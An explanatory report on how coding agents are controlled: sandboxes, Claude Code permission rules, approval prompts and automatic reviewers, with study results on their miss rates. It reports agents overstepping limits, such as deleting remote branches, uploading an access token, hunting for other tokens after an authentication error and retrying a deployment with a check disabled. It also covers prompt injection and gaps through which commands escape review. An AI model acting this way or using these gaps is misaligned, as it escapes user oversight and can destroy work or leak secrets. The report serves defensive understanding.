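# Operating-system sandboxes and command permission rules for coding agents

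## How a coding agent runs a command and where it can be stopped

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code and runs commands through a program on the user's machine or in the cloud. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor all contain one. The agent runs the commands a programmer would otherwise type into a terminal to build the project, run its tests, install a package or record a change in version control. The same machine usually holds private files, passwords and access tokens, and it is connected to the internet. A wrong command can therefore destroy work, leak a secret or change a system that other people depend on.

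Two kinds of control limit a coding agent. Permission rules and approvals decide whether a command may start, while sandboxes, containers and virtual machines limit what the command can reach as it runs. The two also rely on different information, and most of their strengths and gaps follow from where each one sits on the command's path from the model to the operating system.

### From the model to the kernel

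A model "using a tool" only proposes a call, which another program has to carry out (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026, *From model to agent*). That program is called the harness. In Anthropic's terms, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. The harness provides file access, a way to run commands, the permission checks and the loop that links actions together.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a request. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, and the model returns either a final message or a tool call. The harness runs each tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a final message. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for the request "fix the failing tests", in which the agent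 runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the suite again.

When the model calls the shell tool, the Codex harness receives a command, a working directory and a time limit, and starts a new process on the machine. From then on, the command runs like any other process on the operating system. The shell, which interprets command lines, reads the command and starts the program it names. That program may start a child process, which may start its own. For example, a test runner might start an interpreter, which loads the test files, and one of those files might start a database. Only the test runner has to appear in the command the model proposed.

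These programs can reach the disk and the network only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file, connect to a host or start a process, a program makes a system call, which is a request that the kernel grants or refuses. A program's requests go to the kernel no matter how many steps separate the program from the model.

### Why the child processes have all the user's rights

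The kernel normally grants or refuses access based on a process's identity. On Linux, every process carries numeric user and group IDs, which the kernel uses to determine which files the process may access. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, a child process inherits copies of its parent's IDs, and the real user ID stays the same when the process loads a new program. Some specially marked programs switch to another effective ID, but an ordinary test runner does not. The harness therefore runs with the IDs of the user who started it, and the shell and test script inherit them, so the agent has no identity separate from the user's. On Windows, a process token carries the identity and privileges instead.

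Child processes also inherit a copy of the environment, a list of named values that a program receives when it starts, as the Linux man-pages' *environ(7)* explain. Programmers often keep access tokens there. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the company's AI red team, lists keys in environment variables alongside cloud credentials and SSH keys in the home directory. Sandboxed processes can often access these secrets even when the task doesn't require them. Blocking file reads doesn't keep a child process from getting a token in its environment, because the token is already in its memory.

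"If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too," Anthropic writes. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex likewise runs with a real user's permissions and can do everything that user can do, which is why OpenAI wanted a sandbox around its commands. Inheriting a user's permissions is reasonable for programs that the user chose and trusts, but a coding agent chooses the programs itself and may have just written some of them.

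### The two points of control

Before a command starts, the harness can compare its text with permission rules, which are stored patterns that allow matching commands, forbid them or send them for approval. It can also show the user an approval prompt, a request to accept or refuse this one action, or pass the command to an automatic reviewer, a second model that decides in the user's place. The conversation is available at this point, so a person or a reviewer can also consider whether the user wanted the action at all. They cannot observe the program's behaviour because it has not run yet.

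While a command runs, the kernel handles each file access and network connection, but it has no record of what the user asked for. A sandbox is a set of limits on file and network access that the operating system enforces on a running process and every process it starts. Sandboxes use Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock, seccomp and bubblewrap on Linux. In each case, child processes inherit the limits much as they inherit user IDs. According to Anthropic's documentation, the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

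NVIDIA considers controls in the harness insufficient by themselves because the harness can't observe or restrain a subprocess once it has control, and attackers commonly use a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, reduces the matter to two settings a user should choose separately: what the agent can access and when it must ask for permission.

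This division is not exact, because some actions never go through the shell. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code describes two ways to reach the same files, through the harness's built-in file tools or through the shell and its child processes. A control on one does not automatically cover the other. Codex has a similar gap. Bolin notes that its sandbox applies to the shell tool Codex provides, while tools from MCP servers (add-on programs that give an agent more tools) must enforce their own limits.

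### One test run at both points

Suppose a user asks the agent to fix failing tests, and the agent proposes the project's usual test command. The test files include a script that reads a credential file in the user's home directory and sends the contents to a host the project has never used. The script might have come from a dependency, a stranger's contribution, or the agent itself.

Anthropic's documentation reproduces the approval prompt that Claude Code displays for a command like this one. The prompt shows the description "Run the test suite", the command, and options to accept once, accept and not be asked again, switch to automatic review, or refuse. Everything on the screen is accurate, and even an attentive user has no reason to refuse. A rule that allows test commands matches this one, while a rule against destructive commands doesn't, since the text contains nothing destructive.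 A rule that forbids reading that credential file doesn't help either, because such rules cover the agent's own file tools and the file commands that the harness recognises in the shell, but not a script that opens files itself.

An automatic reviewer can better assess a script that the agent wrote during the session, because the script's text is in an earlier tool call. If the script was already in the project, Claude Code's reviewer does not have its text, because it receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the contents of files the agent has read.

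When the command starts without a sandbox, the script can open the credential file because it runs under the file owner's user ID, which is what the kernel checks. The script then opens a network connection, which nothing blocks. The test runner prints its results, the harness appends them to the prompt, and the agent continues working on the bug.

With a sandbox, both requests go through a second check, and the outcome depends on the policy. The read may well succeed, because Claude Code's sandbox by default lets commands read almost the entire computer, including credential files unless the user has listed them for protection.

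The theft fails when the command tries to connect, because a sandboxed command has no direct route to the network. Its traffic has to pass through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the hostname against a list of allowed domains that starts empty. Depending on the settings, a host that isn't on the list triggers a prompt naming it, a check by the automatic reviewer, or a refusal. Wiesen describes similar defaults for Codex, where commands can read files almost anywhere, write only inside the project's workspace, and reach the internet only if the user grants access. In Claude Code, though, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on, so only the first point of control is active on a fresh installation.

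Limits on file access and limits on network access depend on each other. According to Anthropic, a compromised agent could send out SSH keys if the network were open, and it could tamper with system resources to regain network access if the file system were open.

### Four causes of harm

The test script is one thing that can make a run go wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the product's automatic reviewer, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

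The first is overeager action, in which the agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes cases where agents deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database.

An honest mistake is a misjudgement of how far an action's effects will spread. For example, the agent may assume that a shared resource is a test copy or that someone else's branch is its own. Such mistakes can be hard to distinguish from overeagerness. In one logged case that could be classed as either, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it.

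Prompt injection redirects an agent from the user's task through text planted in material the agent reads. That text can be in a repository, a pull request, the version history, a file of instructions for agents, or the reply of an external tool. The attack works because the loop described above puts tool output into the same prompt as the user's request, and the model has to work out from the text which parts are instructions and which are data. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an operating system without isolation between processes. All four agents it examined mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context. Those were general-purpose assistants, not coding agents, but Codex also appends tool output to its prompt. Codex labels messages with roles that indicate how much weight the model should give them, which helps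 only as far as the model follows the labels.

The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for misalignment.

Sources disagree on which cause deserves the most attention. NVIDIA calls prompt injection the primary threat, while Anthropic tuned its reviewer to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had real examples of those. They probably differ partly because a red team studies attackers, while an internal log records what happens to a company's own engineers in everyday work. The log entries show that overeager actions and honest mistakes happen, but not how often.

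Anthropic's remedy for all four causes is to block the action, but the two points of control don't catch the same actions. Deleting remote branches uses a connection to a code host that the user has probably allowed, so a network limit would let it through, though a person who read the command might have stopped it. A network limit would stop the test script, which a person reading the command might have allowed.

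### Why an agent tries another route

The loop continues after a refusal or an error. The message is added to the prompt, which still contains the user's goal, and the model chooses its next action based on both. This makes the agent useful when a test fails, but the same process occurred in two more of Anthropic's logged cases. One agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Another retried a deployment with a preliminary check switched off after the deployment failed that check. Each agent treated a boundary as another fault to fix, which explains its behavior without a hostile motive.

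A sandbox creates similar obstacles. When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a connection, the harness includes the name of the blocked host in the result, and the model may then propose running the same command again without the sandbox. There is often a good reason to do so, such as a tool that cannot work inside the sandbox. The rules and approvals at the first point of control then determine whether the retry runs.

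Each refusal from Anthropic's automatic reviewer includes an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. This may well help, but it is only guidance to a model, and Pirch and colleagues observe that later text in the context can override such guidance. A control therefore has to stop the agent's later attempts as well as its first. Anthropic concedes that a rule forbidding a shell command covers the form Claude usually produces but "isn't a security boundary around the program".

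Controls can be compared by which routes they close, how they disrupt the user's work, and what data can still get out. For example, a sandbox that leaves files readable and blocks the network except for a short list of hosts stops the test script from connecting to the unknown host. It also makes package installations fail until the user grants network access, as UT Austin's slides warn about Codex. The script could still send anything it can read out through a host on the list.

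## Permission rules in Claude Code

A permission rule in Claude Code is a line in a settings file that names a tool and, in most cases, a pattern in parentheses. `Bash(npm test)` matches that exact shell command, and `Read(./.env)` matches reading that one file. The user lists each rule under `allow`, `ask` (which prompts for approval) or `deny`.

The harness applies these rules regardless of what the model attempts. Many projects also have a CLAUDE.md file containing instructions for the agent, such as never to publish code. According to Anthropic's documentation, these instructions influence what the agent tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

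### One decision, step by step

When the model proposes a tool call, Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules. It applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. For example, if a user denies all AWS CLI commands but allows the one that lists stored files, Claude Code still refuses to run it. Likewise, a matching ask rule triggers a prompt even when a narrower allow rule also matches. On 6 November 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that a broad deny rule also overrides a session's ask rule for one exact command.

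With this order, an allow rule added later can't weaken a deny rule, but a user also can't deny a family of shell commands and then allow one of them. File rules are a little more flexible. For example, a deny list can block every environment file except a sample one. However, an exception in a project's settings can't cancel a deny rule from another settings file.

A deny rule that names a whole tool removes the tool from the model's context, so the model never proposes it. If the rule includes a pattern, the tool stays available and Claude Code blocks matching calls.

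If no rule matches, Claude Code checks whether the command is in a built-in set of read-only commands, which includes `ls`, `cat`, `grep` and read-only forms of `git`. These commands run without a prompt in every mode, although in auto mode they may wait for the automatic reviewer. Users can't edit the set, but they can add an ask or deny rule for any command in it.

A "read-only" command changes nothing, but it may still print a file that contains a password. Users who want to keep the agent away from credential files have to add deny rules for them or turn on a setting that restricts reads outside the working directories.

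Some commands from the set still trigger a prompt in Manual mode, where the user answers approval prompts. One is a process listing that could print environment variables and the tokens in them. Another is a `git` command that runs after a change to a different directory, because that directory can contain hooks, which are scripts that `git` runs automatically. Claude Code also prompts when it can't fully parse a command, and it treats any command longer than 10,000 characters the same way.

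The permission mode determines what happens to all other calls. Manual mode prompts the user. Auto mode passes the call to the automatic reviewer, and according to Anthropic it has been the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283. The `dontAsk` mode, intended for unattended work, refuses any call that would have caused a prompt. Bypass mode runs the call. Deny rules apply in all of these modes, including bypass.

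### What "don't ask again" stores

The approval prompt for a shell command usually offers "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves an allow rule. The prompt shows the rule's pattern, such as `npm test *`, which covers `npm test` with any arguments.

Claude Code normally writes the rule to a local settings file at the root of the repository. The rule then applies to every later session in that repository, including sessions in subdirectories and in other working copies linked to the same checkout. Approvals of file edits last only for the rest of the session, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*.

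Claude Code offers the option to approve an action permanently only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. Otherwise, the user can approve the action once or write a rule by hand. When the user permanently approves several commands on one line, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each command that needed approval, up to five. For example, permanently approving `git status && npm test` saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` doesn't need approval.

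The user who chose this option saw one run of the tests, or perhaps only its name, but the saved rule covers all later runs, even if the test files have changed.

### How Claude Code matches a command

A rule without an asterisk matches one exact command. An asterisk matches any text, including spaces, so the words before the first asterisk limit the rule. `Bash(git log *)` allows commands that display a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` allows everything `git` can do, including deleting branches and publishing commits. Claude Code warns at startup about allow rules that put the asterisk before the subcommand (the word, such as `log`, that selects what the program does).

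A space before the last asterisk also affects which commands a rule covers. `Bash(ls *)` covers `ls`, with or without arguments. `Bash(ls*)` also covers `lsof`, an unrelated program that lists open files, because its name starts with `ls`.

A shell line can contain several commands joined by operators such as `&&`, which runs the second command if the first succeeds. Claude Code splits the line at these operators and checks each part separately. It runs the line without a prompt only if every part has its own approval, and refuses the line if any part matches a deny rule, even if that part is inside a loop or another command.

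Some programs only run another command under certain conditions. `timeout` stops a command after a set time, and `nice` lowers its priority. Claude Code has a short, fixed list of these wrappers and removes them from a command before matching it against permission rules, so a rule for `npm test *` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`.

Claude Code is stricter with other wrappers, such as `watch`, which repeats a command at intervals. A wildcard rule for `watch` can't approve it in advance, because such a rule would approve any command that came after the word. However, a broad allow rule does approve whatever follows when the wrapper is a tool that prepares a development environment and then runs a command inside it. For these tools, Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each inner command, naming both the tool and the command.

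A command can also send its output to a file. A rule that allows the command doesn't cover the file, so Claude Code checks the destination as if the agent had edited it directly. Version 2.1.257 added the corresponding check on files that a command takes as input, and version 2.1.269 added a check on files written by `tee`, a program that copies output to disk. Anthropic has evidently added these checks as it found forms of command that earlier versions didn't cover.

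In most of these details, Claude Code applies allow rules narrowly and deny rules broadly. If a command begins by setting an environment variable, an allow rule matches only if the variable is one of a few that Anthropic considers safe, while a deny rule matches whatever the variable is. When a file is a symbolic link, which points to another file, an allow rule applies only if both the link and its target match, while a deny rule applies if either does. This causes some unnecessary prompts, which seems a reasonable trade for fewer accidental approvals.

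### A small rule set at work

The following settings suit a JavaScript project whose owner wants the agent to test and commit freely but not to publish anything:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)", "Bash(git commit *)"],
    "deny": ["Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

`npm` is the project's package manager, `git commit` records a change on the user's machine, and `git push` sends recorded changes to a server.

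| Proposed command | What Claude Code finds | Result in Manual mode |
|---|---|---|
| `git status && timeout 60 npm test` | A read-only command, and an allowed command once the wrapper is gone | Both parts run without a prompt |
| `npm test && npm install` | An allowed command and one that no rule covers | The user gets a prompt |
| `git commit -m "Fix date parsing" && git push` | An allowed command and a denied one | Claude Code refuses the whole line |

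The third line shows a drawback of this approach. The commit is harmless and a rule allows it, but it doesn't run because it shares a line with the push. The agent has to propose the commit again as a separate command.

*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) reports 64 refused shell commands over seven weeks of ordinary work in June and July 2026, under rules that kept a coding agent away from part of a research code. In 54 of the 64, the agent had chained several commands together and only one of them contained a guarded term, but the harness refused the whole chain. These figures come from one team using its own rules, and they count each retry separately, so the proportion will differ elsewhere. But agents chain commands habitually, so anyone who writes deny rules can expect some such refusals.

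### What rules do well

Permission rules cover every kind of tool, including the non-shell tools that the sandbox doesn't restrict. The agent uses those to read files, fetch web pages, call MCP servers and hand tasks to other agents. For example, a rule can block all of an MCP server's tools or allow web fetches from a single domain.

Permission rules can also target a single operation. A rule can block a push but still allow downloads from the same code host, which a network limit can't easily do. A user who wants to approve each push personally can put `git push` under ask instead of deny, and Claude Code will prompt them whenever the command matches, even in auto mode. In bypass mode, a matching deny rule may be one of the few checks left.

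Permission rules also work on native Windows, which Claude Code's sandbox doesn't support, because Claude Code matches them inside its own process without relying on the kernel. Rules for PowerShell, the Windows shell, have the same form. A rule for a PowerShell command also covers its common abbreviations, which Claude Code translates before matching.

An organisation's administrator can impose rules on all its users through managed settings, which take precedence over every other source. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, checked this against Anthropic's documentation in November 2026 and notes that even command-line arguments can't override managed settings. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* therefore recommends managed deny rules for paths the agent should never touch. A sample file in Anthropic's guide for administrators blocks two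 file reads, disables bypass mode and makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules from user, project and local settings. That last setting also removes the rules users have accumulated through "don't ask again".

Mods, which are add-ons that run code inside Claude Code, are an exception. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks if the machine has no managed settings and the session has no Team or Enterprise login. If either is present, the deny rule holds by default. Soldani advises users to treat an installed mod as part of the permission system, which seems right given that a mod can override a deny rule.

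### What the text of a command leaves open

These rules match the text of a command, but for many ordinary commands the text doesn't determine what will happen. `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration defines as its tests, a build tool follows a build file, and an interpreter such as Python executes the program it receives. The code that a command runs can change while the command stays the same, and in a coding project the agent is often the one changing it.

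The deny rules in the rule set above therefore block less than they appear to. The push rule stops the agent from running the usual push command directly, but it doesn't stop a test script from pushing, because that command never passes through Claude Code. The file rules don't block scripts that open the files themselves, as in the earlier test run, or a shell search through a whole directory.

An allow rule for an interpreter, such as one that allows Python with any arguments, approves any program the agent can write in that language. Such a program can read and delete files or open network connections with all the user's rights. The rule therefore differs little from one that allows every shell command, although it looks more selective in a settings file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that nearly half of active command-line users had one of these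 two kinds of rule in June 2026.

An allow rule takes effect before auto mode's automatic reviewer is consulted, so a broad rule would let the most dangerous commands through unreviewed. Claude Code therefore suspends some rules when a session enters auto mode, including blanket permission for the shell, wildcard rules for interpreters, and rules for the commands that package managers use to run scripts. It restores them when the session leaves auto mode, so they have their full effect in Manual mode.

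Anthropic describes this list as a best effort based on real usage and concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". Programs that can start other programs are common on Unix-like systems, many have a harmless main purpose, and users keep installing more.

Narrow rules, such as Anthropic's example of a rule for `npm test`, stay in force in auto mode. This is sensible, because reviewing every test run would slow the agent down and usually bring little benefit. But if the user had once chosen "don't ask again" for the test command, the credential-stealing test script from the previous section could start without review by a person or a model.

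A denylist fails when its author leaves something out, whereas the risk with an allowlist is an entry that can do more than its author expected. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 real denylists from GitHub could not fully block the operations they were meant to block. A longer list would leave fewer gaps, but to close them all, its author would have to anticipate every program on the machine that can perform the same operations.

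Rules that try to restrict a command's arguments have a similar problem. Anthropic calls such patterns fragile and gives web addresses as an example, because a command can write the same address in several ways or reach it indirectly. To restrict web access, it suggests denying the shell's download programs and allowing chosen domains through the agent's own web tool. The shell may still have other ways to reach the network, so Anthropic also advises adding the sandbox's list of allowed hosts wherever the restriction must hold.

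Users who need finer control can write a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before each tool call. The hook receives the full text of the command and can refuse it, force a prompt or let it proceed without one, though it can't overrule a deny or ask rule. It can apply more complex logic than a wildcard pattern, such as checking every address in a command against a company's list, but the check still happens before the program runs.

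## Human approval and automatic review compared

When no permission rule settles a command, a person or an automatic reviewer has to decide whether it runs. In a controlled study that Anthropic published in August 2026, people and auto mode reviewed the same dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped far more of them.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, and answered approval prompts. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

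The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
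| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. Testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed and about 15% of those it caught, so the two tended to miss the same ones. These testers would have added very little as a second check, though a person who read every prompt carefully might have added more.

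Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue seems the likely explanation, but part of the drop could be because people who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

The test setting limits how far these figures apply elsewhere. Testers had no files of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read each prompt than a programmer at work. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful, or less careful if they assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier for both the testers and auto mode to catch. Real cases often depend on whether the user wanted a particular branch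 or database changed, and auto mode does worse on those.

The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's separate tests on harmless commands, described below, show that auto mode does not refuse everything. The artificial setting may well exaggerate the gap between 89% and 13.6%, but its effect would have to be very large to reverse the result.

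### How prompts lead people to switch the control off

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The figure in Anthropic's March 2026 article was 93%. Most prompts concern routine commands that should be approved, so a high approval rate isn't a problem in itself. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they are willing to refuse the agent. The two rates are only loosely comparable, because users can reject a plan for poor design rather than danger, and most people find a plan easier to judge than a shell command.

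Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval prompts. A programmer may face dozens or hundreds a day, often in the middle of other work. Accepting a prompt without reading it almost always turns out fine, so users get into the habit of doing it. Prompts also stop the agent until the user answers, so if the user is away for an hour, the agent may spend most of that time waiting for approval to run one harmless command.

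Many users respond by getting rid of the prompts, some with the broad allow rules described earlier. In June 2026, 5% of active command-line users allowed every shell command, and another 43% had a broad rule for an interpreter. 49.5% had written some allow rule for the shell by hand, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

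Some of these choices are sensible. The 62% includes people who permanently approved only their test command, and bypass mode is reasonable in a container that holds nothing valuable. The interpreter rules are harder to defend because the user may have forgotten them by the time they matter.

OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes users who switch to Full Access, Codex's bypass mode, which removes both the sandbox and the prompts. A sizable minority of internal users kept the sandbox but allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside it. Others approved commands they didn't fully understand. A control that interrupts people too often can therefore protect them less than a less strict one they would have kept.

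Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade each one for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

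Unlike the tester study, this evidence comes from real work, but users chose their own modes, so those who chose auto mode may have been doing different or less risky tasks. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode suspends the user's broadest allow rules and applies the remaining permission rules. It then lets read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory proceed without review. Anthropic exempted those edits because they make up most of routine coding, a review would delay each one, and users can inspect them afterwards through version control. The reviewer still checks edits to a few sensitive locations that hold the repository's state and Claude Code's configuration. It also checks most shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and changes to files outside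 the project.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups such as file reads. Claude Code leaves out the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision by claiming, for example, that the user implicitly agreed. It also leaves out tool results, so text planted in a file or web page can't reach the reviewer directly.

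Withholding the agent's messages and tool results from the reviewer also removes information that would sometimes help. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a query or made it up. Anthropic tried including the messages and results, but the reviewer then did worse on a set of overeager actions. The reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only the tool calls, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

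The reviewer is instructed to judge an action's effect as well as its wording. It checks the action against a list of forbidden categories, then a list of exceptions, and then the user's request. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting branches on a shared server, since the user may have meant only the local ones. By default, auto mode trusts the working directory and the remote repositories configured for it at the start of the session, and treats everything else as external.

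Users can also set limits in the conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. The reviewer rereads that message on every check, so the restriction is lost if Claude Code omits the message when shortening a long conversation to fit the model's context. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that has to hold.

Each review has up to two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no in a single token, without reasoning, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. Most actions pass this stage, which keeps the delay small for ordinary commands. If the first stage flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

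If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs that reached the limit, since there was no user to ask. It now blocks the action and lets the agent keep working, so a few mistaken refusals no longer end a long job, but a persistent agent has more chances to find a way around a refusal.

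### The March error rates and later changes

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions before its March article: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

| What Anthropic measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
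| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also allows some actions that the first stage correctly flagged. Blocking 8.5% of harmless actions would interrupt the agent often and might push users back to bypass mode. At 0.4%, false alarms are rare, and the agent usually has to retry once after each.

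The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For instance, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history on the server. Changes to the instructions fixed such cases but did more harm than good overall.

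Anthropic described auto mode at the time as a substantial improvement for people who used bypass mode and "arguably a regression" for those who reviewed every action carefully. The August study doesn't contradict this, because it measured what paid testers did, not what careful review could achieve. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

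The reviewer has changed considerably since March. It now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default instead of Sonnet 4.6. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewer. The reviewer also receives information on whether a push or pull request would go to a public, private or trusted repository, since the same push can be routine or a leak depending on its destination. Anthropic has added many forbidden categories, including weakening a test that guards security behaviour and printing a live access token into the conversation. The reviewer should block some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even when the user asks for them, and the user then has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

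Other changes made auto mode more permissive. It used to block direct pushes to a repository's main branch, but now allows them by default if the content passes the other checks.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against a set of successful attacks, and Apollo then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, so the improvement evidently extends beyond the attacks Anthropic could study. The 7% rate doesn't replace the 17% figure, because Apollo designed its cases to find weaknesses, while the 52 overeager actions Anthropic used came from everyday work.

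### Ambiguous requests and hidden effects

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests where the user's general aim was clear but its limits often were not. They wrote 128 requests to delete stale branches, cancel old jobs, restart services or remove old files. Each request had a fixed policy for which items the agent was allowed to touch, and similar items belonging to other people or other environments were nearby. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe under the policy.

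Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0%. Some of these never reached the reviewer because auto mode exempted file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions. When the usual command-line program wasn't available, the agent often made one of these exempt edits to the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. The reviewer also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did assess and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% in bypass mode.

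Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, since they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. The file-edit result also depends on their setup, in which a project file stood in for a live service and changing it could cancel someone's job. Changing a local file has no such effect in most software projects. The reviewer's own misses are more worrying, because they match the weakness Anthropic found in its 52 cases. The model can recognise a deletion and still misjudge whether the user authorised it. The tests date from April, before most of the changes described above.

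A different problem arises when the danger is in code that a command runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a project tool that also deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so someone who reads only the request and the command can't tell the two apart.

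With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the agent ran without approval. On SABER, a broader benchmark with 682 shell tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. Wu and colleagues used the official Claude Code program with its own rules and two stages, but the reviewer was another company's model and the agent was a third company's. The results are therefore better evidence about the design than about how often Anthropic's current product fails.

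A stricter reviewer can prevent more harm but also block much safe work. When Wu and colleagues gave their own reviewer the full conversation, harm fell to 17.6%, but the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Their system, Caper, first runs each command in a container without network access, then gives the reviewer a short summary of the files it changed and the connections it attempted. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. With Caper, harm fell to 7.8%, and only 1.0% of the safe twins were blocked.

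When Caper replaced the reviewer inside Claude Code, using the same two models, harm on the hidden-tool tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Running the command first adds only about half a second per approved command, but it works only while every effect stays inside the container. Caper can't take back a message already sent to an outside server, and a program could behave differently on a later run.

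### Auto-review in Codex

Auto-review, the automatic reviewer that OpenAI released for Codex in April 2026, has a narrower job. Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, and anything the sandbox allows runs without review. Auto-review decides only on requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the main cases, which include running a command with wider permissions, reaching a blocked network address and editing a file outside the writable area.

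Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times. Overall, Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review.

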